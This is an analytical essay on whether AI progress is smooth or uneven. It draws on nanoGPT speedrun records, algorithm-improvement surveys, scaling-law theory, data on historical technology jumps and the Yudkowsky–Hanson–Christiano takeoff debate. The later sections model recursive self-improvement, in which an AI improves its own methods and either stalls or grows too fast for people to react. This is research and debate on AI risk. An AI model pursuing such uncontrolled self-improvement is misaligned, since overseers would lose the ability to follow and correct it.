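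None of these rates includes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho and a colleague estimated for the research institute Epoch AI in 2025 that switching to such models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer takes more compute to produce. At Ho's earlier average rate, a tenfold gain would take about 2.2 years. Reasoning models are another large improvement that goes by a single name, and a study limited to training efficiency would leave it out.

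### The nanoGPT speedrun

A public contest gives a much more detailed record of one small search. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contributors try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change almost anything except the stream of training text. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, publish every record with its date, time and code. These are some of the first 41:

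| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change | Cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline | – |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 30% |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser | 21% |
| 5 | 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Four changes to the network and its starting weights | 32% |
| 9 | 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | Shortcuts between layers and other changes | 24% |
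| 12 | 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, with a much longer context | 30% |
| 21 | 26 January 2025 | 2.933 | Smaller batches of training text | 2% |
| 22 | 24 May 2025 | 2.990 | Faster sharing of gradients between chips | 0.8% |
| 29 | 3 September 2025 | 2.731 | Flash Attention 3 and a new attention schedule | 3% |
| 40 | 4 October 2025 | 2.358 | A change to how early layers feed the prediction, tuning | 4% |
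| 41 | 24 October 2025 | 2.345 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 0.6% |

Record 22 is slower than record 21 because the organisers tightened the timing rules and updated the software in between. Record 21 took 3.014 minutes when retimed.

Five of the 40 improvements in this list (records 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12) account for 54 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The gain is strongly concentrated, but much less so than in Gundlach's decomposition, where a single change accounts for 72 per cent.

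By March 2026 the contest had reached 77 records from 36 contributors and a time of 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Its figures extend the comparison of early and late records:

| Period | New records | Minutes, start to end | Average cut per record | Time to halve at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 to 2.933 | 12.8% | 2 months |
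| January to May 2025 | 0 | 3.014 after retiming | – | – |
| May to October 2025 | 20 | 3.014 to 2.345 | 1.2% | 14 months |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 36 | 2.345 to 1.43 | 1.4% | 6 to 7 months |

The average gain per record fell by a factor of ten and stayed low, but progress became about twice as fast in the last period because records came more often. A forecast based on the first eight months would have put the time at about two seconds by March 2026, but it was actually about 86 seconds.

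Some late steps were still large for their time. In January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) saved 5.6 seconds, mostly by giving the network extra information about pairs of neighbouring text units. The record then stood somewhere between 91 and 141 seconds, so the saving was 4 to 6 per cent, at least three times the average.

The contest depends on volunteers, whose effort was far from constant. The gap of almost four months in early 2025 may only mean that few people were working on it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when many optimisations were already in place, and then fell by a fifth. In the post's discussion, the contributor behind most of the fall called the improvements "pretty surface level" and said they came from six months of looking at language models in free time. Easy improvements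 were still available, so at least some of the stall came from a shortage of people looking for them.

An AI system called Station found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that human contributors had missed for months. Station holds one of the four records set up to March 2026 that METR credits partly to AI agents.

The contest also started with a large stock of ideas from elsewhere. METR classified the techniques with the help of an AI model and attributed a speedup of 6.7 times to imported ones, 3.0 to adapted ones and 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, came from an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later records. Early progress was fast partly because other researchers had already done the searching, and the contest's record doesn't include their effort.

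### A longer record from computer science

One contest and one family of language models are a small sample. Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed 113 algorithm families in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. An algorithm family is a set of methods for solving the same problem. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* gives the example of sorting, a family of 25 algorithms that includes bubble sort and merge sort.

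About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

Problem size matters here much as model size does for transformers. Bubble sort needs up to about n²/2 comparisons to sort n items, and merge sort needs about n log₂ n. Merge sort therefore needs about 7 times fewer comparisons for 100 items, and about 25,000 times fewer for a million. Someone who sorted only short lists would call merge sort a modest improvement.

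Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, which covers the same 113 families, warns that a few case studies are unlikely to represent the whole field. For example, on inputs of a million items, methods for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum improved much faster than hardware, while methods for building self-balancing trees did not.

The problems in the survey differ greatly in how far their solutions improve, as they would if the search space were uneven. But some families stopped improving because they had reached a limit. According to *Algorithm Improvement*, a keynote talk about this research, nearly two-thirds of the problems have an asymptotically optimal algorithm, meaning that no other algorithm's running time can grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. Nobody has a comparable proof for training language models, so a stall there could be due to a limit, a hard region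 of the search space or a lack of interest. The survey also covers only exact algorithms, which are guaranteed to find the right answer, and their improvements may come in larger jumps than improvements to a training recipe.

### Large steps made of small ones

A single named improvement can include a lot of separate work. Record 5 in the speedrun combined at least four changes. Record 12 cut the time by 30 per cent by adopting FlexAttention, but METR notes that the contributor essentially moved the code to a sophisticated library that others had built. If the list showed each programmer's contribution separately, the improvement might look gradual.

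The same objection applies to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012 and left out later variants, which makes the improvement look larger. An early transformer also differs from an LSTM in several ways, and their experiments didn't test those differences separately. Attention, the transformer's central component, was already used alongside LSTMs in translation systems before 2017.

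At Ho's average rate, efficiency rises 77-fold in about 4.2 years. If the ideas inside the transformer accumulated gradually from 2013 to 2017, its advantage at 2017 budgets was no more than the usual trend would have delivered. This makes the objection strong against the claim that the transformer was a discontinuity. It is weaker against the claim that the slope is uneven, because slope depends on the gain per unit of effort, not the number of steps. A hundred small improvements found in one easy year would also make a region steep, just as a single large improvement would.

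The objection also can't explain why the transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale. Most of the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave roughly the same percentage gain at every scale in their experiments, so the transformer seems to be a different kind of improvement as well as a larger one.

### Failed work and the case for uneven slope

The record of successes leaves out the failed attempts, which make up most of the search. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described the work behind one speedrun submission by three Yale students. They tried about two dozen approaches, including new optimisers, schedules and activation functions, and most made the result worse. One succeeded, cutting the time by 0.6 seconds, from about 81.8 to 81.2.

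In each failure, the replacement had to fit many other parts already adjusted to the old component, which is how ruggedness slows a search. Several new optimisers needed more training steps to warm up than the roughly 1,500 available. Starting with shorter sequences should have saved about three seconds, but the code had to be recompiled every time the length changed, which took more time than it saved. New schedules performed worse than old ones that contributors had tuned by hand for months.

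The students also found a test for a local optimum that takes little compute. They added a setting whose starting value left the network unchanged, then let training move it. When the setting controlled how sharply each attention head focuses, training pushed it back to about 1 within 200 steps, so the existing design was already close to the best value. When it controlled how much of a word's own information to remove from the output of attention, training moved it to a different value for each head, between 0.08 and 0.96, and this addition became the successful change. djdumpling calls the existing code a "tight local optimum", but only in the directions that earlier contributors had explored, and adding a part opened another direction.

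AI agents have since made it possible to record the failures at scale. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a related track that allows changes mainly to the optimiser, the schedules and the starting weights. The runs cut the number of training steps by 2 per cent, from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, and used about 14,000 chip-hours, or more than 230 for each step saved.

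These omissions affect the comparison of early and late records. Effort alone could explain the fall in gain per record only if each early record took about eleven times as much work as each late one, and nothing in the evidence suggests that. Early gains came from steps such as tuning a learning rate or installing a new version of PyTorch, the software library behind the code, while late ones could take dozens of failed experiments. Counting the failures would probably make the decline in slope look steeper. The contest is good evidence that slope can fall sharply within one search, at least for people who start from the published literature. Changes in effort better explain the contest's stall in early 2025 and its faster pace from late 2025, because the size of each gain hardly changed while the number of records did.

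For language models as a whole, the evidence is less direct. Gundlach and colleagues tested refinements to the transformer that together gained a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, during years when the field was growing. The earlier step from the LSTM to the transformer had gained a factor of about 77 at 2017 budgets. Differences in effort seem unlikely to explain that contrast, although the tested refinements are only a selection and nobody has counted the work that led to the transformer. The evidence on the size of individual gains gives good support to the second premise, that the space of AI designs is uneven for those who search it. It is much less certain whether whole periods of AI research were easier or harder per unit of effort.

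## How total progress can stay smooth over an uneven space

Total AI progress can be smooth even if the space of AI designs is very uneven. Developers may put more effort into a region when it turns out to be hard, and gains in many separate lines of research may average out. If either effect reliably smooths total progress, the third premise fails.

### When effort follows difficulty

Yudkowsky, who named roughness, partly agreed in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, a post from the 2008 debate. He conceded that progress might look exponential over short enough periods, because people shift their investments until an extra unit brings the same return everywhere. If the rate of return then holds steady and people reinvest what they earn, growth is smooth and exponential. But he expected growth to become faster than exponential once computers did the research.

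When the total workforce is fixed, moving people between projects softens a slowdown slightly but amplifies a speedup, so keeping progress steady also requires changing the total effort. Suppose 100 researchers are split equally between two lines of work, and the gain in each line is proportional to the square root of the number of people in it. If one line becomes half as productive, total progress falls by 25 per cent if nobody moves and by 21 per cent if people move to wherever they add most. If that line instead becomes twice as productive, total progress rises by 50 per cent if nobody moves and by 58 per cent if they do.

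That seems to have happened with computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that the same figures fit three different readings:

- Density depends on time, and doubles as the years pass.
- Density depends on investment in factories and research, which grew even faster than density, so returns were diminishing.
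- Density depends on the optimisation pressure that human researchers apply, thinking at a certain speed.

It is hard to tell these readings apart from the historical record, because time passed, investment grew and researchers kept thinking all at once. But they lead to different forecasts. If investors froze their spending, density would keep doubling every two years under the first reading but grow more slowly under the second. If researchers could think ten times as fast, the doubling time would still be two years under the first reading but about ten weeks under the third, provided that factories and experiments kept up. Yudkowsky thought it silly to suppose that progress would have kept to the same timetable if chip designers had been running on the latest chips.

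The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) have since measured the effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on an earlier version of the study, reports that this productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep chip density doubling on schedule.

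These figures can be used to estimate what would have happened without the extra researchers. If productivity falls by 6.8 per cent a year while density doubles every two years, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more work than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers and a first doubling that takes two years, ten doublings would take about 41 years instead of 20, and the tenth would take seven years. This estimate assumes that difficulty depends on the density already reached and that twice as many researchers work twice as fast.

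Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first did. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each would be adding nearly two million times as much. Research effort grew by only about 7 per cent a year while density grew by 41 per cent, so for research at least, Yudkowsky's second reading is wrong if taken literally. The slope of chip research therefore fell steeply when measured in doublings but rose enormously when measured in transistors. Doublings are the right unit for asking whether Moore's law will last. In either unit, the change could not be seen from the density curve alone.

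The same thing can happen in a space with sharp boundaries. Suppose a laboratory wants its product to improve by 10 per cent a year. It needs 100 researchers for the first five years, 400 for the next five, when it is in a hard region, and 50 for the five after that. If it can hire and dismiss people freely, the product improves by exactly 10 per cent every year, as it would if the work needed 100 researchers throughout, and the roughness shows only in the number of researchers employed. But if the laboratory can never employ more than 200, the rate of progress halves when it enters the hard region, which then takes about ten years to cross instead of five.

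Extra effort can also prevent slowdowns more easily than reduced effort can prevent leaps. A chipmaker with a schedule to meet has good reason to hire more people when the work gets harder, but a company that discovers an easy region has no reason to cut staff, and its investors will probably want to put in more money. In AI, training compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If AI research has been getting harder, that growth could have hidden it, and the difficulty would become visible soon after the growth stopped.

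A different economic theory would make the search space almost irrelevant. In some growth models, people produce ideas by combining existing ones. Taken three at a time, 100 ideas form 161,700 combinations, and 200 ideas form more than 1.3 million. Ideas soon far outnumber the people available to explore them, so the pace depends on the number of explorers. Yudkowsky replied that any theory with more ideas than explorers would fit the data equally well. He also doubted that the supply of really good ideas is unlimited, and suggested that the quality of ideas might follow a bell curve or a power law. Whether separate gains average out depends heavily on which distribution is right.

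### Averaging and its limits

Hanson compares minds to cities, which work well mostly because lots of details are right. This is an argument from averaging, and how much averaging helps depends on how many details there are and how much they differ in size.

Suppose an AI system has n equally important components, and each improves by random jumps of the same size, on average once a year. A single component makes no progress in 37 per cent of years and jumps at least twice in 26 per cent. Across all n components, the yearly number of jumps averages n. If the jumps are independent, its standard deviation is √n, so total progress typically varies from year to year by a fraction

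√n / n = 1/√n

of its average. That is 50 per cent for 4 components, 10 per cent for 100 and 1 per cent for 10,000. With 100 components, about 19 years in 20 bring between 80 and 120 jumps. Each component advances in fits and starts, while the total looks almost steady.

The result changes if a few jumps are much larger than the rest. Suppose one jump in 100 has size 100 and the others have size 1. With 100 components, the total is then about 99 in years with no large jump (37 per cent of years), about 199 in years with one (another 37 per cent), and about 299 or more in the rest. The typical variation is now 50 per cent, and bringing it back to 10 per cent would require about 2,550 components.

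Adding components can smooth total progress even more slowly when jump sizes follow a power law, meaning that the chance of a jump larger than x is proportional to x^(−a). If a = 1.5, the typical variation with n components shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so cutting it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many components, compared with 100 times as many for equal jumps. If a is below 1, adding components doesn't help at all, because the largest jump remains comparable to all the others put together.

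Two changes account for most of the gains in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could identify in language models. The gains in the nanoGPT speedrun were less concentrated.

Averaging also fails if the components tend to jump together. If the yearly gains of any two components have a correlation of 0.1, total progress varies by at least 32 per cent, no matter how many components there are. A new architecture or a faster chip could easily cause such a correlation by improving many parts of a system at once.

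Adding up the gains makes sense only if a strong component can make up for a weak one. Suppose instead that the system works only as well as its weakest component. After ten years, 100 components have had an average of ten jumps each, but the weakest has typically had about three. Performance has therefore risen in about three sudden steps, whereas the sum of the same jumps would have risen smoothly.

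Developers would presumably notice the weakest component and assign more people to it. Averaging and moving people between components therefore keep progress smoother together than either does alone, but they can't keep it smooth when nobody knows how to fix a component.

### Separate skills under a smooth loss curve

Language model training may be a case where averaging smooths out uneven progress. As models get larger, their average loss falls smoothly and roughly follows a power law, a regularity called a scaling law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this smooth curve is made of many small jumps. In the paper's model, a network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful quanta first. The probability that the kth most frequently useful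 one helps with a randomly chosen prediction is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

Once the network has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the missing ones:

∫ k^(−(α+1)) dk, taken from n to infinity, = n^(−α)/α

The removable loss is thus a power law in the number of skills learned. If every skill uses the same number of weights, a model twice as large learns twice as many skills, and the loss follows the same power law in model size. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rare skills require a much larger dataset, and the exponent for data is instead α/(α + 1).

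After a network has learned n skills, the next one removes about α/n of the remaining loss. With α = 1, that is roughly 10 per cent after ten skills and 1 per cent after a hundred, so the jumps soon become too small to notice. The usefulness of the skills follows a power law with a few very large values, but the total stays smooth because the network learns the most useful ones first. If it learned them in random order, the loss would drop sharply whenever it learned a common skill. Researchers have no comparable guarantee of finding the most valuable improvements first, so research may not progress smoothly even when training does.

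Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network receives 100 random bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The most common subtask appeared about 25 times as often as the tenth. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted power law.

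Their evidence from Pythia, a family of real language models of different sizes, is less clear. Average loss followed a power law with α = 0.083 for the first six models, but the largest one didn't fit. Loss dropped sharply at one model size for a few individual words, but for most it improved at several sizes. This could mean that predicting a word usually takes many skills, or that learning isn't made of separate skills. They also sorted 10,000 predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. Group size fell with rank at an exponent of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 the theory predicted, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

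Later experiments have looked for the jumps more directly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated changes in loss by example and by the direction in which the weights moved. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and found a group in which 97 per cent of the examples required carrying a 1. Grouping by loss alone never got above 51 per cent. More than a third of the groups had breakthroughs after the overall loss had levelled off. They found similar hidden breakthroughs in a Wikipedia-trained model with 40 million weights, a tiny model by current standards.

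Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging across tasks smooths the loss curve. In a network learning 64 odd-or-even tasks, the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop in a typical single task. They have not yet tested their account on natural language. Gradual learning may also underlie the jumps on individual tasks, since *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly build up internal features before suddenly mastering a task.

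Skills also depend on one another, which the original model leaves out. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Tasks that combined two abilities, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", usually came after their parts. Such dependence could make total progress less smooth, because one missing skill can hold up many others, but a stable order makes it easier to predict what comes next.

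A smooth power law is weak evidence for the quantization model, because other mechanisms can produce one. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. The loss followed a power law even though nothing in the data does. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent of the data scaling law from properties of the text, including how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance.

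The model also has a mixed record at predicting exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it accurately predicts how quickly loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses it to explain why a larger model helps less when text is scarce, since repeating the same text doesn't supply new rare skills. The toy tasks prove that a smooth curve can consist of jumps, and evidence from small language models suggests that some real curves do.

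### Whether competition closes off large leaps

Christiano (2018) bases his case for smooth progress on developers rather than skills. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He applies this to AI that matches or exceeds people in general, and adds that a slightly worse version of such AI would already transform the world.

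Suppose an excellent system would take ten years to develop, while versions that are 50, 70 and 90 per cent as good would take seven, eight and nine. A single team working in secret could wait and surprise everyone in year ten. If many teams compete, those that sell an earlier version make money, so the best product available rises from 50 to 70 to 90 to 100 per cent. It would jump straight from nothing to 100 per cent only if every competitor missed or ignored all the useful steps in between.

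Sometimes a project has no useful intermediate steps. For example, nine-tenths of a bridge carries no traffic. Similarly, a tiny change in the design of Fermi's uranium pile separates a reaction that dies out from one that keeps doubling. Christiano's argument works best where partial success is valuable and many teams can measure it.

Smooth progress need not be slow. Christiano holds that a gradual transition means faster progress beforehand, because weaker systems will be changing the economy before the strongest ones exist. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous, saying that people who expected a gradual transition usually also expected AI's large effects to be further off.

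*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, who repeats some of Hanson's arguments and adds new ones. Hanson's case was about how lumpy innovation is. In terms of the averaging calculation, he expected n to be large and very large jumps to be rare. He also preferred to rely on growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking theories against data. When Yudkowsky cited the modest difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains, Hanson replied that this evidence was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns.

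Yudkowsky answered partly that he had given many reasons why growth might contain an upward cliff, and only one of them had to be right. Five independent reasons with a 20 per cent chance each would make a cliff 67 per cent likely, but with a 5 per cent chance each they would make it only 23 per cent likely. The number of reasons therefore matters less than how plausible each one is, and Hanson was asking him to demonstrate that plausibility.

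Yudkowsky's other answer was that improvements tend to stay within the projects that make them. In 2008 a programmer writing a new AI system could sometimes obtain prepared data, but had to build the thinking part from scratch. If all projects have incompatible designs, an improvement in one doesn't help the others. The project that reaches an easy region then pulls ahead alone, and averaging over its competitors is irrelevant. He accepted that some very general insights might spread, but observed that only a few algorithms had come into general use.

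AI research no longer works that way. Anyone can now download a trained model such as GPT-OSS-20B, and METR's analysis of the nanoGPT speedrun attributes the largest part of the speedup to techniques imported from elsewhere. This sharing makes it harder for one project to leave the rest behind, but it doesn't guarantee smooth progress for the field as a whole. If everyone adopts the same large improvement within a few months, the competitors stay close together while the whole field jumps. Hanson and Christiano's arguments are therefore stronger against a leap by one developer than against a leap by everyone.

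### How often technologies have jumped

Past technologies give some idea of how common large jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the strength of chess programs. They chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others. Discover magazine reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples.

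They compared each new data point with the earlier trend and expressed the difference in years. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has gained 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. Since only five years have passed, the jump counts as 95 years. They recorded jumps of more than 10 years and called those of more than 100 years large. They then judged whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend.

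| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 100 years | 15 |
| Jumps of more than 10 years | 88 |
| Jumps of more than 100 years | 39 |
| Robust jumps of more than 100 years | 14 |
| Events that caused those robust jumps | 10 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one large, robust jump. Because of how they chose the trends, AI Impacts treat their results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, not as an estimate for technology in general. The count also depends on which curve seems the natural one to measure jumps against. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when measured against linear or exponential trends, but none against a hyperbolic one.

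The frequency of jumps depended heavily on what was measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked features of products, such as the height of a building, which are only part of what the makers want. These trends contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six other trends tracked something close to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person could gin in a day, and they contained two jumps. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but they brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying to improve, although six trends are not many.

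A search for jumps can also miss changes of pace. After the discovery of a new superconducting material in 1987, the record temperature for superconductors began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. A British jet of 1956 was only 19 years ahead of the trend in airspeed, but the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. A search space with long easy and hard regions would produce such changes. But AI Impacts did not measure effort, so the faster pace might also reflect a rush of people into a promising field.

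Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of more than ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, but the trend before AlexNet was based on only two years of results.

Ten years is also a very high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. At Ho and colleagues' average rate, algorithmic efficiency rises about 33,000-fold in ten years. The transformer equaled only about four years of progress at that rate, and reasoning models about two. Century-sized jumps are uncommon even in trends chosen because they looked likely to contain them, but the study provides almost no evidence about jumps of two to five years, the size we would expect from AI's largest known improvements.

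## When the search improves the searcher

The fourth premise in the case for taking roughness seriously is that AI systems now do part of the work of designing their successors, so this year's gains can speed up next year's search. An easy region then improves the searcher as well as the product, and a hard region holds both back. If this effect is strong, jumps worth two to five years of progress could matter much more than their size suggests. Yudkowsky drew his boldest conclusion from this premise.

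### The argument that AI will stall or explode

Yudkowsky set out the argument in December 2008, in a sequel to the post that defined roughness. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Searchers that stay the same have produced fairly regular curves. Natural selection did so with brains, and human brains have made knowledge grow roughly exponentially.
2. An AI that rewrites its own methods is both the searcher and the thing it improves.
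3. Feedback then magnifies every irregularity along the way, including hard stretches, windfalls of computing power and new insights.
4. Progress at a pace people could follow would need returns to diminish at just the right rate, with rough patches in just the right places.
5. That coincidence is unlikely, so the AI will either stall or improve too fast for people to react.

Only strong feedback has this effect. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) describes someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there, and would compound only if they kept reinvesting. A test for strong feedback is whether an unexpected extra $10,000 would raise later earnings much.

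Yudkowsky applied this test to the chipmaker Intel. He guessed that giving its engineers computers from ten years earlier or later would change the 18-month doubling time of chips by only a month or so. A commenter replied that nobody could design modern chips on such old machines. If the engineers were instead software running on the chips, each doubling would halve the time to the next, from 18 months to nine and then to four and a half. In that idealised case, all the doublings would happen within three years.

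A commenter called Phil objected to the fourth step. Yudkowsky had also said nobody could predict the curve mathematically, so Phil asked how he could exclude a takeoff lasting six months. Yudkowsky answered that these are different problems. Astronomers can estimate the size of the small gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth later, even if they can't predict its exact path. He thought speeds convenient for humans were a similarly small target, just as temperatures humans can survive are rare in the universe.

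Phil replied that the AI would start inside the target. People would improve it, possibly for many years, and even afterwards it would depend on the human economy for its parts. This seems right, so the argument has to show that feedback would quickly push a human-paced process out of the human range. It can't treat the AI's speed as a random draw from all possible speeds.

Another commenter objected that growth rates form a continuum, with no value that separates slow from fast. *Why AI may not foom*, a later essay whose title uses Yudkowsky's word for explosive self-improvement, similarly argues that bank balances and rabbit populations also grow by feedback, but slowly enough for people to understand and control.

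### How returns determine the shape of growth

The two sides were partly arguing about different numbers. Toby Ord's paper for Forethought starts from an equation that separates them:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's capability, k sets the initial pace of improvement, and r measures how strongly that pace responds to capability. Doubling the capability doubles the pace if r = 1, less than doubles it if r is lower, and more than doubles it if r is higher. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year.

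| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |
| 30 years | 6.25 | 20 | – |

With r = 0.5 the AI keeps improving itself, but its percentage growth rate falls. As Hanson pointed out in the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, several factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. With r = 1 growth is exponential, and with r = 1.5 it reaches infinity after 20 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equation would stop fitting before then, but it could describe much of the growth up to that point.

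The commenter was therefore right that k has no special value, but r does have one, at 1. As capability rises, the growth rate falls if r is below 1 and climbs if r is above 1. Even so, crossing that line may make little practical difference. After 30 years, the AI in the table would be 14 times as capable with r = 0.9 and 35 times as capable with r = 1.1, so the outcomes differ, but neither is a stall or an explosion.

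How precisely returns must diminish depends on how far capability rises. The percentage growth rate is kA^(r−1), so a millionfold rise in capability multiplies that rate by only four if r = 1.1, but by a thousand if r = 1.5. Yudkowsky's target is narrow if capability rises a long way and r could take almost any value, but he didn't estimate the size of the rise or the range of r.

The starting pace is also hard to estimate because it depends on the unit. *Why AI may not foom* imagines an AI that matches the whole AI research community after 80 years of human work. The AI adds one year's worth of research per year, or about 1.3 per cent, so its software would take more than half a century to double in quality. But this calculation measures quality in years of research, which makes past progress linear by definition. If we measure algorithmic efficiency instead, and human researchers double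 it every eight months, an AI that matched them would also double it in about eight months.

### Returns that change along the way

In a rough space, r is not a constant. Ord describes an economic model in which AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing hardware, and the exponent becomes

r = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how far extra researchers speed up the work and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.3 and growth accelerates. If the search enters a region where β = 1.2, r falls to 0.6 and growth slows in percentage terms.

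Suppose r is 1.5 while capability (A) rises from 1 to 10, 0.5 from 10 to 100, and 1.5 again after that. At A = 1 the AI improves by 1 unit a year, and its rate of improvement doesn't jump when r changes.

| Climb | Time with the hard region | Time if r stayed at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.37 years | 1.37 years |
| 10 to 100 | 1.37 years | 0.43 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.37 years | 0.14 years |
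| 1,000 to infinity | 0.63 years | 0.06 years |

Someone who measured returns during the first climb would predict infinity after two years, but it takes 4.7. Someone who measured them in the hard region would expect the rise from 100 to 10,000 to take 18 years, but it takes 1.8. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because weak returns in one region can be offset by stronger returns elsewhere. He still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion.

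Ord also considers what happens if the rate of improvement varies slightly from point to point. This usually affects when growth becomes explosive rather than whether it does, unless the rate falls to zero or below at some point. But in a system close to the threshold, tiny differences in returns lead to very different long-run behaviour.

The delay from a given obstacle depends on when the search meets it. Suppose r stays at 1.5 and an obstacle halves the rate of improvement over one tenfold climb. In the right-hand column of the table, this adds 1.37 years if the climb is from 1 to 10, but only 0.14 years if it is from 100 to 1,000. The order of easy and hard regions did not affect the total time under steady pressure, but it does with strong feedback, because a search that has already become fast gets through the same obstacle sooner. The premise that feedback enlarges unevenness therefore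 holds best early in the search.

### The time each round takes

All these calculations assume that a gain speeds up the search immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some positive minimum, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, however much each cycle adds.

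With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting capability of 1, the smooth equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds the square of the current capability at the end, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, which is extraordinarily fast growth but still finite after every round.

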